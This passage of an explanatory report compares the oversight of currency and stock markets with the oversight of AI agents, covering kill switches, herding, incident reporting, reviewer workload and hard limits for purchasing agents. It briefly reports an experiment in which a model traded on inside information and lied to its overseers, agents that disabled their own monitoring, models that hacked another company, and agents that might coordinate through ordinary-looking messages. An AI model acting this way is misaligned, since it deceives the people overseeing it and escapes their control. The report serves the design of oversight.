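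Breeden said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she expected that this could change quickly. The Bank's concern has grown since then. By the end of September its governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted a kill switch even before regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's own assessment that month covered agents at different institutions reacting to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). None of these warnings describes a market failure that AI agents have already caused.

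Experiments may help show how likely herding is. In June 2026 the BIS Innovation Hub, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank launched a simulated market, described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). Agents built on large language models will manage portfolios alongside agents that follow fixed rules, and researchers will look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike. BIS also plans to explore ways of influencing the agents' behaviour. The project had no results at its launch. Because it studies how agents divide money among investments, it may reveal much about herding over days or weeks but little about the seconds in which an order book empties.

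Breeden hoped that simulations could also show whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI caused a meltdown. Stopping every venue together would avoid the problem of 2016, when one safeguard may have removed a price that other venues relied on. But in spot currency trading, someone would have to halt dozens of platforms and direct connections in several countries, along with dealers' internal matching. Nobody could establish within seconds that faulty AI had caused a fall, given that BIS took 14 weeks to analyse the 2016 episode and found no single cause. In practice, a price move would have to trigger the switch, as with an ordinary circuit breaker, so it would sometimes halt a market that was reacting correctly to bad news.

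### Stronger limits or supervisors with their own AI

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that writes standards for trading firms, thinks existing rules on models and algorithmic trading already manage many of the risks of AI in trading well. Its review, *AI in Trading* (2026), which Breeden cited when describing current use, is based on discussions with practitioners at member firms. They reported that AI usually supplies one component of a larger system, such as a price forecast, and that people can still intervene. FMSB accepts that firms will find it increasingly hard to explain how complex models reach their outputs, so it recommends that they monitor the outputs instead and keep independent limits between the model and the market.

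At Citigroup, hard limits outside the algorithm stopped most of a huge error, whereas staff who monitored its output stopped none of it. The case also shows that the right kind of control is not enough if its threshold is wrong or one office lacks it.

Herding is a more serious difficulty for FMSB, because each firm's controls cover only that firm. In one of the review's examples, two dealers use agents that learn from live trading in corporate bonds. The agents might withdraw their offers at the same time, or mistake the effect of their own trades for a signal and trade faster. FMSB answers that other automated systems pose similar risks, which firms address when they validate and test their models. But neither dealer can test its agent against the other's, which is private. FMSB concedes that this much autonomy would strain the current rules, and its reassurance depends heavily on such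 agents not yet being in use.

*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) considers the opposite case, a crisis in which everyone acts together. When a shock hits, each bank has to choose between holding its assets and selling before the others do. The first to sell gets the best price. AI would speed up this choice, so a crisis that used to take days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that keeping people in charge of each decision would not solve this, because people can't supervise at machine speed and firms that remove them gain an edge over firms that don't.

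Danielsson and Uthemann want supervisors to have AI that connects directly to financial firms' AI. The supervisor's system would query each firm's system about how it would react to, say, a sudden fall in bond prices. It would combine the answers, look for the point at which many firms would sell at once, and then test possible responses the same way. Firms would not have to hand over their underlying data. For a real crisis, Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically when market indicators cross set thresholds. They would also consider letting the central bank's AI choose the response, with or without a person supervising it. If firms' systems predict that help will arrive in time, they have less reason to start a run.

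This addresses the gap that FMSB leaves, since a supervisor could see a herd forming that no single firm can see. But Danielsson and Uthemann also provide the best argument against it. They say that AI is least reliable when the most important decisions have to be made, because each crisis differs from earlier ones and the data that would explain it arrives too late. A supervisor's AI would face the same problem. Asking firms' systems directly makes up for some of the missing data, but only if their answers in a simulation match what they would do in a panic. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which a language model, told to make profits and obey securities law, traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers.

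Automatic lending at fixed thresholds looks like the sounder of their two crisis tools because it depends much less on an AI's judgement. They acknowledge that firms may take more risk if they can count on being rescued. They suggest fixing in advance what collateral borrowers must provide and how far the central bank will discount its value. The links between AI systems could start on a smaller scale, with no power to intervene. Supervisors could record what firms' systems predict they would do under stress and compare it with what the firms do in the next turbulent week.

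## How far does the comparison with overseeing AI systems hold?

Researchers who study the risks of AI already draw on fast markets, often citing the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, with trading almost eight times as heavy as at the same time the day before. Prices fell and rebounded within half an hour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) recounts that US regulators traced the fall to one very large order in share-index futures and the selling by high-speed algorithms that followed it. Later research concluded that the algorithms did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting brief imbalances between buyers and sellers.

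Hammond and colleagues treat the crash as an example of a feedback loop, in which each system's actions change the conditions the others react to. Arms races and ecological collapses can have the same structure, but flash crashes happen much faster. Competition pushes firms to use systems that act faster than the people overseeing them, so Hammond and colleagues expect more instability as fast AI agents spread. They suggest regulators could require pauses, or a return to earlier strategies, when behaviour crosses a threshold. For the most important systems, they would consider controlling when models are updated and limiting how many agents may interact.

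Chin treats the crash as a precedent for "gradual loss of control", in which small disruptions weaken society until one event causes a catastrophe. Trading firms took years to automate, and then the market collapsed in minutes. Chin concludes that such a failure doesn't require a sudden jump in what AI can do.

The crash supports both arguments only in part. It shows that fast systems can amplify a shock, but not that they would have caused one without the large order. The crash also reversed within half an hour, whereas people who gradually hand over control of an economy might never get it back.

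### The BIS findings applied to AI

BIS did not apply its 2018 report to AI oversight, and nobody else appears to have, so the following table is an original comparison.

| Currency markets | Closest counterpart in AI | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trading takes place on many venues | Agents run at many firms | Firms can watch their own agents; EU officials can ask model providers for information |
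| Dealers match client trades internally | Companies use AI internally | Outsiders depend largely on what companies disclose |
| A prime broker's name hides the trader | An agent acts under a user's name | Tracing actions to agents is still a research problem |
| There is no full consolidated tape | There is no shared record of agent activity | Some incident reporting exists, but no count of ordinary activity |
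| Central banks do near-time and medium-term monitoring | Overseers monitor live and investigate incidents | Companies do some live monitoring; EU officials have begun asking about incidents |

The comparison holds only loosely for hidden traders. A prime broker knows which client is behind each trade, and an investigator can ask the broker, but a person whose account placed an order may not know which of several AI agents placed it, or which other agent's message prompted it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) lists attribution as an open research problem.

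Incident reporting is the closest equivalent in AI oversight to a consolidated tape. The OECD has an AI Incidents Monitor and a common reporting framework. The European Commission (2025) said in draft guidance that it wants reporting under the EU's AI Act to align with both where possible.

One of the Act's two reporting duties requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act's chapter on these models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, but may not cover future incidents.

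The other duty, in Article 73, covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says these systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The Commission expected this reporting to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, the rules for listed uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 73 will probably produce few reports before those dates.

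Even full reporting of incidents would not provide a record of ordinary days, which every currency analyst has. If reported incidents doubled in a year, agents might have become less safe, or firms might be running twice as many of them. Nobody could tell which without knowing how much work the agents had done.

EU officials have also started to investigate. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such questions are a form of medium-term monitoring because they can help to reconstruct a failure, but they don't let officials watch one as it happens.

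### Is speed the shared problem?

Currency prices can update every few milliseconds, but an AI agent that compares suppliers or repairs a program often works for minutes or hours, which in principle gives a person time to step in. If speed were the main obstacle to oversight, most AI agents would be easier to oversee than a trading algorithm.

But people overseeing markets have also failed to stop errors that unfolded slowly. On 1 August 2012 faulty software at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent out unintended orders for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The blogger meelod, in *Useful Is Not Governable*, points out that automated emails had identified an error in the order router before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alerts. Citigroup's staff also had the right alerts on a screen in 2022 and did not act on them. In both cases the main problem was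 that warnings did not reach someone who understood them and could stop the orders, and slower software would not have fixed that.

With AI agents, the volume of activity may be a greater obstacle to oversight than its speed. If a company's agents took 50,000 actions a day and a reviewer needed two minutes per action, checking everything would take about 1,670 hours a day, the work of more than 200 people. Two people could check a random 1%, but if 50 of the 50,000 actions were harmful, they would find only one every two days on average.

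Automatic screening helps a great deal. If a program flags 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces about 545 alerts a day, 45 of them real. Two or three reviewers could handle that.

This assumes that a reviewer can recognise a harmful action in two minutes. That may be enough for a refund email, but a change to a company's software can take much longer to judge. At 20 minutes per alert, the same company would need 23 reviewers. Because only one alert in twelve would be real, they would also be tempted to approve actions without checking them properly. meelod describes an exhausted employee who clicks "approve" because the queue is long and the system is usually right. Breeden's doubt about having a person approve everything an agent does therefore applies to slow agents too.

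Speed still matters when many agents do the same thing at once. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three language models a fake news headline about a share they held, and all three sold the whole position. The researchers then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that decided the same way. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because all their orders arrived within a single decision cycle. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large shares did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline. Automatic halts that did not wait for a language model, combined with hard limits on losses, prevented the crash.

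Each of those agents made only one decision, so the crash came from their acting together rather than from any one agent's speed. The same could happen outside trading if thousands of agents run on one model and a bad update reaches them on the same morning. Wang and Saxena argue that agents in healthcare, law and software lack similar controls, but their simulation tested only a share market, where one agent's sale immediately lowers the price that the others see. Many agents in other fields affect one another less directly.

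Speed matters less than whether overseers can respond before the harm becomes irreversible. Sterling's order book emptied in 17 seconds in 2016, which left overseers almost no chance to respond. They would have hours to respond to a mistaken purchase order that the supplier won't ship until the next day, provided that someone notices the mistake.

### What markets have that AI lacks

A trade has a price and a quantity, so a firm can add up a thousand trades and compare the total with a limit. An agent might send an email, delete a file and book a flight within a minute, and no common unit covers all three. meelod notes that a position limit is clearly defined in trading, but an equivalent limit for an agent could apply to spending, outside messages, access to sensitive data or irreversible actions.

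The best reply is that an overseer can use different units for different purposes. Within a single use, a company can count refunds, deleted records or euros spent. It can also sort actions by permission instead of size, as meelod does by distinguishing what a system may propose, prepare, carry out with approval, or never do. This works well inside one company but much less well for a government that wants to combine data from thousands of companies, because a total of "agent actions" would mix harmless searches with payments.

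FMSB's advice to monitor what a model produces instead of trying to explain how it works is also less useful for AI agents, because their actions are harder to judge. Software can instantly check a trading model's order, but properly checking an agent's 40-page legal summary may take as long as writing it.

Another objection is that AI can do harm slowly, whereas market losses show up at once. If hiring software unfairly rejects applicants, for example, there is no sudden price drop to alert anyone. But medium-term monitoring is meant for slow changes, and a company can track results over months.

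Suppose the software shortlists 20% of men and 16% of women, with 500 applicants of each sex a month. After one month, the standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance, is about 2.4 percentage points. The 4-point gap is only 1.6 times that, so it could easily be chance. After four months the standard error is about 1.2 points, and chance becomes a poor explanation. By then, 80 fewer women would have been shortlisted than if the software had selected them at the same rate as men, and the company would still have to check whether the applicants' qualifications differed. Monitoring can catch a slow harm, but often only after many people have suffered it, and only if someone recorded the results.

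Baselines also go out of date faster for AI. Project Rio compares today's currency market with the previous four weeks, which makes sense because most of the same traders are still there. When a company replaces the model behind its agents, last month's figures come from a system it no longer uses. Adding a tool or changing the data an agent can search may have a similar effect.

The company can reduce this problem by running the new model on last month's tasks and comparing its choices with the old model's before switching. It can then switch a few agents at a time and keep the old model ready in case it has to switch back. But the test becomes less informative with every step at which the two models differ. If the new model sends a supplier a question that the old one never sent, for example, the records contain no answer.

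Central banks can also buy the data they need from trading venues, whereas no government can buy a feed of what AI agents are doing. But much of the data about financial markets exists because governments required it, as the EU did with its reporting rules for bonds and derivatives, and they could do the same for AI. A record of agents' work would be far more sensitive than a list of prices, since it could include medical details, private messages and business plans. A sensible first step would be to collect counts, such as how many tasks agents completed, how many actions automatic limits blocked and how often staff shut an agent down. These counts would supply the record of ordinary activity that incident reports lack.

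Even with better data, overseers might not see how agents affect one another. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, and that agents may coordinate through messages that look ordinary even to someone who can read all of them. The BIS method partly addresses this because it mostly measures the state of the market as a whole, so an analyst can see that offers have vanished even without knowing why. Overseers of AI could likewise watch for shared results, such as many companies' agents suddenly choosing the same supplier, but they would need data from all those companies.

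AI agents may also interfere with their monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### A company's purchasing agents

Purchasing suits the comparison because, as in trading, every order has a price and a quantity. For example, a manufacturer's AI agents might place 1,000 orders a day for parts and supplies.

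The most useful indicator would be the gap between the price an agent pays and the cheapest comparable quote. If three suppliers quote €98, €100 and €104 for the same part and the agent pays €104, the gap is about 6%. Central banks use a similar analysis to judge the cost of their own trades. The company could also track the number of orders per hour, each supplier's share of spending, and the share of orders that staff cancel or return.

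Each indicator needs a baseline for the type of product and the time of the month, since many factories restock at regular intervals. As with currencies, the company would want both a four-week and a one-year comparison. Before switching to a new model, the company could have it choose from last quarter's quotes and see how its choices differ from the current model's.

The hard limits would carry over most directly. The company might allow €5,000 per order and €50,000 a day to any one supplier. If a faulty agent tried to place 40 orders of €4,900 with the same supplier, each would be within the order limit, but the daily limit would block all orders after the tenth. A new supplier, or a change to a supplier's bank details, would need a person's approval. meelod similarly suggests that an agent that compares vendors shouldn't be able to sign contracts or release payments by default.

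The payment system has to enforce these limits, because the agent can break a limit that exists only in its instructions. Wang and Saxena examined seven published programs for trading agents and found that none enforced a limit on losses or positions outside the language model. The company also needs a way to cancel orders the agent has already placed, since switching off the agent won't cancel them.

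All of this could work perfectly and still miss a supplier that sells substandard goods. Say an agent finds fire-resistant cable for 3% less than usual, from an approved supplier whose safety certificate is false. The order is small and no limit applies. Staff have no reason to return the cable, so the agent would appear, by the indicators, to be doing its job slightly better than before. The company would find out only by testing the cable, or after a fire.
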